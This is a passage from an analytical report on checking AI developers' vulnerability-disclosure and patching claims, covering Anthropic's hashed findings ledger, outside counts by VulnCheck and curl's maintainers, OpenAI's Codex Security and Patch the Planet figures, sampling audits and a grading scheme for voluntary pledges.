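For each finding on the ledger, Anthropic prepares a document that gives the project's name, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. It then computes the document's hash with SHA-3-512, a standard function with a 512-bit output. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash.

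A match shows that Anthropic had the text when it published the hash, so the company can't wait for somebody else to publish a flaw and then claim to have found it earlier. It also can't quietly raise its original severity rating.

The commitment dates are less certain. In May, Anthropic said the ledger could prove when it had made each commitment, and its *Disclosure ledger* described a hash as "published immediately" after an outside firm had validated the finding. By November, Anthropic was saying that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. The wolfSSL entry, for example, is dated 26 March, but the ledger went online on 22 May, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the earlier date.

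Saved copies of the ledger would solve this for later entries. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied Anthropic's main figures to the open-source security mailing list on 23 May and noted that the ledger had 1,611 entries. His message is good evidence of the number of entries that day, but it does not preserve the hashes, as an archived copy of the whole list would.

The hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real, serious or fixed, because a document describing a false alarm can be hashed too. A developer could hash a thousand guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. Anthropic guards against this by keeping the hashes of withdrawn findings on the ledger, where anyone can count them.

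In April, Carlini and colleagues printed a hash for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor without naming the program. It may now be possible to test the hash, because the dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in Firecracker, which is a virtual machine monitor. This may be the same flaw, but Anthropic will have kept that particular promise only when it publishes a document that matches the hash.

### An outside count

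Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger several times. VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it may benefit if people conclude that a large number of findings means little by itself. But because the ledger is public, anyone can check his counts.

Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found only 27 fixed entries in June, when Anthropic was claiming 88 advisories. Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline. The ledger also left out CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only one that Anthropic's launch announcement listed with a CVE number. Anthropic has since added it.

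Garrity also noticed that two passages in Anthropic's disclosure policy conflict. In one, Anthropic usually waits 45 days after a patch. In the other, it aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier. The two can be reconciled if "details" means a brief notice, but anyone who calls a disclosure late should say which rule they are using.

Anthropic updated the ledger in bulk on 26 August, and Garrity counted again. The table gives his results from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and his November results as Poireault reports them. The last row gives the dashboard's number for comparison.

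| Status on the ledger | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| All entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

The counts add up, and the November total matches Anthropic's. Poireault goes too far in describing the 5,276 entries that are neither withdrawn nor duplicates as validated vulnerabilities, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without a firm checking them.

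In September the ledger showed 202 fixed entries and the dashboard 421. Garrity wondered whether Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and reviewed it too little. A more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic opens an entry only when its disclosure window closes, so a patched flaw probably appears as reported until then. The November figures fit this well, because the ledger's fixed and reported entries total 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total for reports. The 412 patched findings that the ledger doesn't mark as fixed are therefore probably among its 4,866 reported ones.

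But it is odd that so many were still there. Maintainers had patched 421 findings by late August, and the usual 45-day wait for those had ended by about 10 October. Three weeks later, the ledger still listed only 217 as fixed. Anthropic's policy lets it wait longer when a patch is hard to install, and it may have reclassified some of the 421 as duplicates. If neither explains the gap, Anthropic was late in opening about 200 entries.

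Anthropic also seems to have missed the 135-day limit that Carlini and colleagues set in April for revealing a flaw. That limit passed on 4 October for everything reported by 22 May, which was 467 findings, excluding reports that no firm had checked. A month later, the ledger showed fewer than half that number as fixed. Anthropic could also have revealed some unpatched flaws, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that in mid-November the company was giving maintainers another 30 days on serious bugs already past their 90-day deadline before publishing them on the dashboard. Those bugs should start to appear around 16 December.

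The same delay undermines one of Garrity's conclusions. He told Poireault's readers that fixes had stalled, because only 15 more entries had changed to fixed between September and November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, or about three a day, close to the pace of the previous three months. The ledger shows how quickly Anthropic opens its entries, so it is a poor guide to how quickly maintainers write patches. However, nobody outside Anthropic can verify the 208 patches while the entries stay sealed.

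Garrity's finding about earlier fixes holds up better. He found 18 revealed flaws that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June he mentioned a similar case in OpenSSL, where the security company AISLE found a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic can't take credit for these repairs, and under its own definition it shouldn't count them as patched. Garrity expects more such cases as unreported findings get older. That seems right, and users benefit from the fixes no matter who finds the flaws.

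### Whether the findings are real

In September the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). Garrity took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%, which is the share of checked findings that the firms confirm.

Withdrawals are weak evidence against that rate. Anthropic says it may withdraw an entry because the report was wrong, because the issue was already known, or because an edit to the document gave it a new hash. Even if all 419 withdrawals on the November ledger were false alarms that the firms had mistakenly confirmed, the rate would fall only from 94.2% to 87.7%.

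Duplicates reduce the number of distinct flaws but not the rate, because two reports of the same bug can both be correct. If all 1,654 duplicates were among the 6,009 confirmed findings, only 4,355 of those findings would be distinct, but most of the duplicates seem to have been among the reports that didn't go through the firms.

The more serious problem is that the firms check only that a bug is real, while a maintainer also has to decide whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. These judgments can differ widely, as they did for curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Curl has more than twenty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions.

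Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that Alpha-Omega offered him access to Mythos Preview as part of Project Glasswing. He signed a contract, but weeks passed and the access never came. Eventually somebody who already had the model offered to scan curl for him, and he received a useful report on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three of the others described limitations that curl already documents, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also listed other ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

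The one-out-of-five result can't be compared directly with the 90% figure, because five findings are very few, no outside firm had checked them, and there is no sign that the dashboard includes them. Developers had also been scanning curl with other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, for most of a year and had fixed between 200 and 300 bugs as a result. Mythos Preview was searching for what those tools had missed. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, though he also thinks AI tools in general find flaws much better than older code analyzers do.

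A larger test came in November, when curl joined Anthropic's free OSS Scanner. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the results for all 45 issues that Anthropic reported as vulnerabilities, replacing the partial count in Poireault's article. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was wrong in a way that would have created the flaw it described if curl had followed its advice.

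Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the firms' true-positive rate, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Similarly, wolfSSL received 74 reports, of which two were false and five led to CVE records, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). A very high true-positive rate can therefore coincide with few vulnerabilities.

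These results probably make the dashboard look worse than it should. Claude had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low severity, but Anthropic sends the firms the most serious ones first. The curl team had also recently decided to be stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Rare findings can also matter a lot, and Stenberg had earlier credited the scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years. But after the November batch, he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

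### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Garrity looked at the findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated. He found in September that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He concluded that Claude overestimates severity.

Anthropic's comparison with the outside firms looks much better. Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. The firms rated 169 findings lower than Claude did and 56 higher. Of the findings Claude rated high or critical, the firms also placed 96% in that range.

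But this comparison covers only findings on the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Because Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, it is less likely to include findings that a firm downgrades. In May, Anthropic said that 1,587 of the findings Claude had rated high or critical had proved real, and that reviewers had kept 1,094 of those (69%) in that range. The 96% is therefore a poor guide to Claude's ratings of unchecked candidates.

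The maintainers' ratings also have limits, because maintainers don't rate every flaw and projects use different standards. The ratings that exist are usually in advisories. Anthropic says that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't see. That may explain much of the gap, but it also makes the maintainers better judges of how their software is used. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when the two disagree, so a checker counting the serious flaws Anthropic has found should use the maintainers' ratings where they exist.

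Garrity wants Anthropic to publish the scoring behind each rating. The usual method is CVSS, a formula that turns answers to set questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, into a score out of ten. Outsiders can currently see only that Claude and a maintainer disagree, but with those answers they could also see where.

### Why there are so few patches

Bruce Schneier (2026), a prominent security writer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on 8 June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data" that he didn't understand. He considered it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

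Some of those details are now public. Readers can look up the 217 findings that the ledger marks as fixed and check the documents against their hashes. They can't do this for most of the other 4,866 findings that Anthropic has reported, so Schneier's complaint still applies to those.

In its May update, Anthropic gave reasons for the low number of patches, including that many maintainers were still within the 90 days they had to fix a flaw. That was a good reason in June, but by November the 90 days had passed for the reports sent before 22 May, and at most 39% of them had a known patch.

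Anthropic also said it probably misses some patches, because maintainers don't always publish an advisory and it then has to search for the fix with Claude. This must be partly true, but if it were the whole explanation, Anthropic would have missed at least 967 patches for the May reports alone, while finding 629 across all its reports. It could test this by having someone pick 50 of those reports at random and check the projects' code by hand.

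The same update gives an average of two weeks to patch a high or critical flaw. That average can only cover flaws that maintainers had already patched. If two weeks were typical of all serious reports, maintainers would have patched the flaws in most of May's by the middle of June.

The evidence is stronger for the remaining explanation, that maintainers are overloaded. Several had told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, though recent reports lower this figure too.

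Stenberg described the overload at curl in late May. The project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Most were detailed and of good quality, so he couldn't dismiss them quickly. For each one he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug had first appeared and, if it was a vulnerability, write an advisory. He was spending almost all his days on this, and for the first time his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. Anthropic was responsible for only some of these reports, since many researchers now use AI tools to look for flaws.

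Anthropic's policy is to try to agree with maintainers on a pace for reports, so holding some back when maintainers want fewer is part of what it promised. Scoring the company only on how many flaws it has reported would penalize it for keeping that promise. But Anthropic has not said how many maintainers asked it to slow down or how many findings it is holding back for them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the backlog comes from those requests and how much from its own shortage of reviewers.

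The pressure may increase in January, when shorter deadlines apply to new reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic acknowledges this and says it will keep including guidance with each report, plus a patch or workaround where possible. At curl, the suggested patches have helped only a little. Stenberg found a few almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

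The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that finding and disclosing flaws is likely to fail as a strategy if nobody looks at whether projects can respond. It points to OpenSSF's Scorecard, a tool that examines, among other things, whether a project's maintainers come from more than one organization and whether the project uses automated security checks. Comparing Scorecard results from before and after an AI developer's help arrives could show whether a project has become better able to deal with reports. Stenberg has made a simpler request, that companies using curl in their products buy support contracts so the project can pay more developers to share the work.

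## Checking patching claims when there is no public record

Critics could count Anthropic's duplicates and late disclosures because the company publishes a ledger of its findings. OpenAI has no such list for Codex Security, its code-scanning product. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026) that Codex Security had "contributed to over 3,000 critical and high fixed vulnerabilities" since its recent launch.

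### Three thousand fixes

OpenAI did not name the flaws or the projects, so nobody outside the company can look up any of the 3,000. It also did not define "contributed", which could mean that Codex Security found a flaw, confirmed one that somebody had already reported, or wrote the patch.

OpenAI also did not say who had rated these flaws critical or high. Maintainers gave those ratings to about half of the Anthropic findings they rated, while Claude gave them to more than nine in ten. If the gap were the same for OpenAI's 3,000 flaws, maintainers would rate about 1,700 of them critical or high. Codex Security may rate severity more accurately than Claude, but outsiders can't check without a list of the flaws.

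VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* notes that in March OpenAI reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from 30 days of beta testing. Dividing the 3,000 fixes by this total would give a poor estimate (26%) of the share users had fixed, because OpenAI counted the fixes from the launch onwards, possibly in different codebases.

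In June OpenAI gave much larger numbers. Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, people had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had counted over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI did not break these numbers down by severity, so readers can't use them to update the April claim. It also didn't explain how the automatic check works. A finding might disappear because a developer repaired the flaw, or because the developer deleted the file for another reason. The 70,000 findings that people marked are therefore better evidence of repairs, although they still depend on users marking findings correctly.

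OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of fixes since. This is partly excusable, because many of the codebases presumably belong to customers who wouldn't want their flaws made public. It could still list the fixes in open-source projects and let an outside auditor check a sample of the rest.

### How Patch the Planet works

OpenAI's other large patching effort, Patch the Planet, leaves much more evidence. OpenAI launched it on 22 June 2026 with Trail of Bits, a security company that received one of OpenAI's April grants. Calif, another grant recipient, helps find flaws, and HackerOne, which runs services for reporting flaws, helps check and disclose them.

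OpenAI pays security researchers to work with open-source maintainers. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the researchers begin by asking the maintainers what help they want, then search the code with OpenAI's models. Before each security finding goes to the project, an engineer reproduces the problem, removes duplicates and reconsiders the severity. The engineers also write and test patches if the maintainers want them. Maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

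More than 30 projects had committed to take part in Patch the Planet by the launch, including Python, the Go programming language and Sigstore, which lets developers sign their software. Curl also joined. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'* calls this notable because Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had been a prominent critic of the flood of AI-generated reports.

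### What the first sprint produced

The program began with a five-day sprint on 19 projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 pull requests and 51 issues. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that the maintainers can merge or reject. An issue is a report on the project's public tracker. Trail of Bits (2026) also published an itemized list whose entries add up to the announced totals.

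| | Merged or fixed | Still open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 37 | 27 | 64 |
| Issues | 19 | 32 | 51 |

The two rows overlap, so adding 37 and 19 overcounts the fixes. For example, the list for NATS, a messaging server, has two merged pull requests and three fixed issues. Judging by their titles, each pull request fixes one of those issues, and the third issue was fixed some other way, so NATS seems to have made three fixes, not five.

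Trail of Bits wrote that it had arrived with patches and that 37 were already merged, but its own list shows that maintainers wrote at least nine of them. Eight of those nine were for aiohttp, a Python networking library whose maintainers fixed the problems within hours of a private report. The 37 also include non-security work, such as a new feature for a cryptography library. Trail of Bits is open about this and thinks its best contributions may have been neither bug fixes nor security fixes.

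The "hundreds" of bugs are harder to confirm. The public entries describe at most 115, and fewer without the overlaps. Trail of Bits explains that several projects take reports privately, and most of those reports were still secret. OpenAI's two launch posts also differ, with one describing hundreds of issues "for review" and the other hundreds of security issues that Trail of Bits had identified. If some of these were still unconfirmed, the number of real flaws could be lower.

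### Later results

Trail of Bits has since built a public record of the program, so Patch the Planet now has something like Anthropic's ledger. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* gives each entry's project, severity and title, usually with a link to the fix. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives these totals for 72 codebases:

| Status | Number | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
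| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, not yet merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

These totals were online by early November but may be a couple of months older. Trail of Bits describes the 2,055 reports on its record as "potential bugs" and includes those closed during triage, when real reports are separated from unimportant ones, so the total is not a count of vulnerabilities. Since the statuses add up to the full total, some of the closed reports are probably among the 1,376 "awaiting a patch".

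Most of the first 200 entries on the record concern one project, Scapy, a tool for creating and inspecting network traffic. Four of them have nearly the same title, about PostgreSQL database traffic stopping Scapy from capturing data. Three are rated medium and one high. They could be four separate bugs or one bug reported several times. A checker would have to open the linked fixes to find out.

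The program's best-known result came in October, when the PHP project fixed two critical flaws in the language, which runs an estimated 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) lists the flaws as CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 and the fixed versions as 8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12, which is enough detail for an outsider to check the repair. Calif began its audit on 30 July at the PHP Foundation's request. The foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix.

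It is less clear how much credit OpenAI should get. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and that the security company Wiz independently found both. Tom's Hardware credits Wiz only with an additional flaw. If Wiz did find both, PHP would probably have learned about them without OpenAI, though perhaps later. Because OpenAI helped to coordinate the response, it could still truthfully say that it contributed to both fixes. The Codex Security claim uses the same word, so it could also include fixes that OpenAI only helped to coordinate.

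The patch also didn't protect everyone at once. PHP 8.1 and older versions received no official fix, but The Indian Express' *Who keeps the internet running* reports that Ondřej Surý, who packages PHP for two Linux distributions, made patched versions of some older releases. Details leaked before the release, and DT Next's *What Is PHP?* describes an attempted attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems four days before the patch. In Reuters' *PHP Foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's director, said the foundation had no evidence that attackers had succeeded before the disclosure.

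OpenAI also planned to publish deeper technical reports as disclosures ended, but set no date. Trail of Bits has published several field reports since June, including one on a testing system that GPT-5.5-Cyber built in a day for zlib, a widely used compression library. These reports mostly explain methods, which other defenders can reuse, rather than what happened to each finding.

### Checking from outside

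A checker can start with the projects that OpenAI and Trail of Bits list, saving a dated copy of each list. OpenAI's launch post also describes flaws it found outside Patch the Planet, and these need separate entries. Some are easy to check. For example, OpenAI gives a CVE number for a Firefox flaw and says Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking contest. For the Linux kernel, OpenAI reports 24 exploits that let an ordinary user gain greater control of a machine, but it doesn't say how many of the underlying flaws have been fixed.

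The next step is to search each project's commits (the saved changes to its code), security advisories and release notes. Searching only for "OpenAI" or "Codex" would miss many fixes, because projects may credit Trail of Bits, Calif or an individual engineer, and the aiohttp fixes appear under the maintainers' names. Searching by issue or advisory number is more reliable. For each merged fix, the checker should also find the first release that includes it, since most users don't run unreleased code.

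To fill gaps in the records, a checker could ask maintainers whether they already knew about the flaw, how serious they thought it was, and how much they had to change the patch. Trail of Bits quotes nine maintainers on its program page, and all of them praise the work. One says the patches needed only minor changes, but another says the findings will take a while to get through, and a third describes hundreds of reports that still need action. Since the program chose the quotes, a checker should also contact maintainers it didn't quote.

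Then the checker can count the merged, rejected and open fixes. Trail of Bits reports 679 patches written, 472 of them merged and 207 open, but gives no figure for rejections. The merged and open patches add up to the full 679. The linked pull requests should show whether maintainers rejected any.

Some fixes will be impossible to find because the flaws are still private. In the PHP case, 71 days passed between Calif's discovery of an exploitable flaw and the patch. A checker who searched PHP's public records in September would probably have concluded that the audit had achieved little. OpenAI says it has found several other significant flaws that are still being fixed. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no disclosure deadline by default, unlike Anthropic's policy. This gives maintainers more time, but it leaves a checker with no date by which a missing fix should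 have become public. If a claimed fix can't be found in public records, the claim should be marked as unconfirmed, not false.

### Checking a random hundred

An auditor could find out whether OpenAI's April claim is roughly right without checking all 3,000 fixes. If OpenAI gave the auditor the full list, the auditor could draw 100 at random and count how many were real fixes of critical or high-severity flaws to which Codex Security had contributed.

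The usual margin of error for a random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of claims that pass and n is the number checked. The margin is largest when half of the claims pass. With 100 checked, that largest margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. In about 19 out of 20 such samples, the true share would be within that margin of the result.

If 80 of the 100 pass, the margin is about 8 points, so the true share is probably between 72% and 88%, or roughly 2,200 to 2,600 of the 3,000. Checking 400 would halve the margin but take four times as much work. The length of the list hardly matters, so the auditor would get nearly as precise an estimate of the share from 100 checks on a list of 500,000 fixes as on one of 3,000.

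Some of the 100 cases will be impossible to settle. If 80 pass, 5 fail and 15 are still private, the share of the sample that passes is between 80% and 95%, before adding the margin of error. Dropping the 15 and reporting 80 out of 85 would be wrong, because private cases may differ from public ones.

Anyone can already try this on the merged fixes in Trail of Bits' record. A random sample of those fixes would include many for Scapy, so it would test the fixes fairly but wouldn't show how well the program served a typical project. To assess that, the checker should draw projects at random and then check some fixes from each.

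A developer has an incentive to name the projects where the work went well, so the projects in an announcement are not a random sample. The maintainers of Patch the Planet's projects also had to apply or agree to take part, and Sherrets and Singh write in *Patch the Planet* that the program picks a focused set of critical projects. These maintainers may well be better organized than most.

Checking more of the named projects doesn't solve this. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 fixes were in projects that OpenAI named, and 90% of those were real, but only 40% of the others were. Someone who checked all 300 would find that 90% were real, while the true figure for the whole list would be 45%.

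### Delivering patches or reports

Patch the Planet is meant to supply fixes as well as findings, and maintainers had merged fixes for 23% of its reports. The figure for Anthropic's reports in November was 12.4%. This is some evidence that sending engineers with patches works better, but Patch the Planet also works with maintainers who asked for help, whereas Anthropic reports flaws in many projects that didn't. The counts also differ, because Anthropic removes duplicates and waits for a release before it counts a fix, while Trail of Bits includes closed reports and counts a patch once it is merged.

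The programs are also more alike than they sound. Two-thirds of Patch the Planet's reports had no patch yet, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can.

The results of the first sprint don't settle the matter either. RustCrypto, a group of cryptography libraries, had merged 10 of the 14 pull requests it received. Go's maintainers had asked for issues only, and all 18 were still open. But the aiohttp maintainers wrote all eight fixes themselves, and freenginx, a web server, fixed five of its eight reported issues without merging any of Trail of Bits' patches. Projects whose maintainers have enough time can apparently do well with good reports alone, so patches should help most where maintainers lack that time.

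Even then, somebody has to review the patch. Barron told Reuters that PHP was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, but that its number of contributors had not doubled. A bad patch can also break something else, and Trail of Bits has released a tool that checks AI-written fixes for this problem.

Curl takes part in both Patch the Planet and Anthropic's scanning service, so its maintainers could compare the hours they spend on a finding from each. A better test would be for one program to send a random half of its confirmed findings with a finished patch and the rest without one, then measure how long each fix took to reach a release. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

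## Scoring the promises

Evidence about defensive pledges ranges from a foundation's confirmation of a gift to a ledger with more than 7,000 entries. To compare pledges, a scorer has to turn this evidence into grades, which are of little use if a second scorer would give different ones. There appears to be no tracker devoted to defensive pledges. The closest is VulnCheck's running count, which covers only Anthropic's findings. But several groups have scored AI and software companies on other voluntary promises, and their results show which rules a scorer needs.

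### The White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to people who report weaknesses in its models. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company, recording a source and a quotation for each answer, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

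OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Apple had joined five months before the cut-off, compared with 17 months for the first signers, so its low score may partly reflect a late start.

The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the answers, but they would have agreed on about half by chance if each had said yes at random 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. A detailed scoring sheet can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

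Companies that disclosed nothing about a commitment scored zero on it, even though only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Eleven companies got 0% for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of them may have had poor security, but others may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. The scores for labeling AI-made audio and images had the opposite problem. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks, although only eight make models that produce such content. A scorer therefore needs a way to record that a commitment doesn't apply.

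Wang and colleagues also published every score, so readers can find mistakes. Their paper gives the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores 0% in the text and 100% in the grid of scores.

### The Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later, bringing the total to 20.

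Three groups checked this promise and got different answers. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies in February 2025, when the frameworks were due. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, which leaves 38% that had, and it gave no company more than a B-. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, shows 11 of the 20 companies (55%) with a published framework. The list collects the frameworks but doesn't grade them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 without a framework in November 2025, which leaves 60% with one. The results differ partly because some companies published late and partly because the Midas Project asked for more than a published document.

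*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

An overall grade can hide a broken or weakened promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, ranked Anthropic first in its AI Safety Index with a C+. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also said Anthropic was one of four companies that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

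ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects broken promises and inconsistent statements by AI companies. It may be useful for finding examples, but because it lists only failures, readers can't calculate from it what share of promises the companies kept.

### Secure by Design

The closest precedent in cybersecurity is the Secure by Design pledge, which the US agency CISA launched in May 2024. Software companies that sign it promise to show measurable progress within a year towards seven goals, such as reducing default passwords. CISA lets each company decide how to demonstrate its progress.

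About six months after the launch, 248 companies had signed but only about 15 had published concrete reports, though most still had at least half a year left, according to The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. Cable, who helped run the program, said CISA would not necessarily remove companies that failed to report, because the public should be able to see who had followed through. He also wanted an outside organization to judge progress, so that CISA would not both organize the pledge and judge who had met it.

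Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) reports 367 signers in June 2026. An undated copy of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to reports from only ten companies and warns that the agency "does not enforce nor verify adherence". Cable had expected the page to show which companies had made no progress, but it omits Google, whose improvements under the pledge he had praised. So a company's absence from a tracker's page may only mean that the tracker has no link for it.

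### Four questions and seven grades

These precedents suggest scoring each pledge on four questions and never merging the answers into one mark:

- **Delivery:** Did the developer give or do what it promised?
- **Persistence:** Did the benefit last for the promised period or, if the developer named none, does it still exist on the scoring date?
- **Reporting:** Did the developer or its partner publish what it gave and what people did with it?
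- **Outcome:** Is repaired software in use, or are fewer attacks succeeding, because of the pledge?

The same grades serve for all four.

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Kept | Evidence shows all of it, by the due date if there was one |
| Kept late | Evidence shows all of it, after the due date |
| Partly kept | Evidence shows some of it |
| Replaced | The original ended, but the same people can use something at least as good on terms no worse |
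| Lapsed | The due date passed or the benefit ended, and evidence shows that the developer delivered nothing or put nothing in its place |
| Not yet due | The developer's own deadline is still ahead and it has not finished |
| No public evidence | Nothing specific in public settles the question either way |

The scorer first asks whether the question applies and enters a dash if it doesn't. A question about persistence, for example, doesn't apply to a single donation. The scorer then checks whether the promise is due and whether there is any specific evidence, in that order, before choosing among the other five grades.

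Developers seldom promise a report and almost never promise an outcome. On the questions about reports and outcomes, "kept" therefore means only that the report or outcome happened, even if the developer never promised it. A scorer may use "lapsed" only if the developer had promised it.

Some cases need rules set in advance because scorers would otherwise grade them differently. If a developer promised "up to" an amount, any confirmed delivery counts as "partly kept", and the grade becomes "kept" once the developer publishes how much it gave. A specific statement by the developer counts as evidence, but the scorer flags any grade based only on such a statement.

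Anthropic's promises can illustrate the less common grades. If it had published nothing about Project Glasswing before its October figures, its promise of a 90-day report would be graded "kept late." If it had ended the partners' access in October and offered them nothing else, its promise of access would be graded "lapsed."

Two people should grade each promise from the same saved evidence without consulting each other, then publish how often they agreed. They will probably agree less often than Wang's team did, because they will have seven grades to choose from instead of two.

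### Asking before publishing

The label is "No public evidence" rather than "Broken" because a developer can keep a promise without outsiders seeing any evidence of it, as OpenAI did while the PHP fixes were still secret.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, scored 27 technology companies on eight promises they had made in February 2024 to protect elections from deceptive AI content (*How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025). One of its ratings was "Commitment not met or no information provided", and 65.5% of these ratings went to companies that had submitted no report. The report's grid shortens the rating to "Commitment not met", so a company that only failed to report looks the same as one that did nothing to protect elections.

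The institute asked for a response before publishing, which is worth copying. Emails released by the Brennan Center (2025) show that it wrote to Amazon on 18 December 2024, named the agreements in question, asked for a statement by 16 January and said it would publish in February. A scorer of defensive pledges can go further and send the exact wording of the promise, the evidence found so far, the proposed grades and one narrow question, such as "What was the list-price value of the credits that recipients had used by 1 December?" That is harder to answer with a slogan than "How is the program going?"

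Many companies won't reply to a scorer's questions. Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 12 of the 27 companies answered the Center's request, whereas 85% gave some information to a US senator who had asked earlier. A scorer without a senator's influence should expect the lower rate, and should also write to the recipients of the money or access. If nobody replies, the grade remains "no public evidence", with the date of the request beside it. If the developer had promised to publish something by that date and evidently hasn't, its reporting has lapsed, but whether it delivered is still unknown.

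A reply should change a grade only if it includes something specific, such as an amount and a date. If the details are confidential, an outside reviewer could see them and publish only the result. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a reviewer could turn a company's safety framework into a list of controls and check each one against internal records and staff interviews. The same method would work for credits. Reviews cost money and can leak sensitive information, but a count of credits used is far less sensitive than a list of unpatched flaws.

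### Fourteen pledges in December 2026

The table lists grades for 14 pledges under the rules. A dagger marks a grade that depends on the developer's word alone. The grades are provisional because nobody has yet asked the four developers to respond to them. This matters most for Meta and Google, whose two entries have the least evidence.

| Promise | Due | Evidence | Delivery | Persistence | Reporting | Outcome |
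|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
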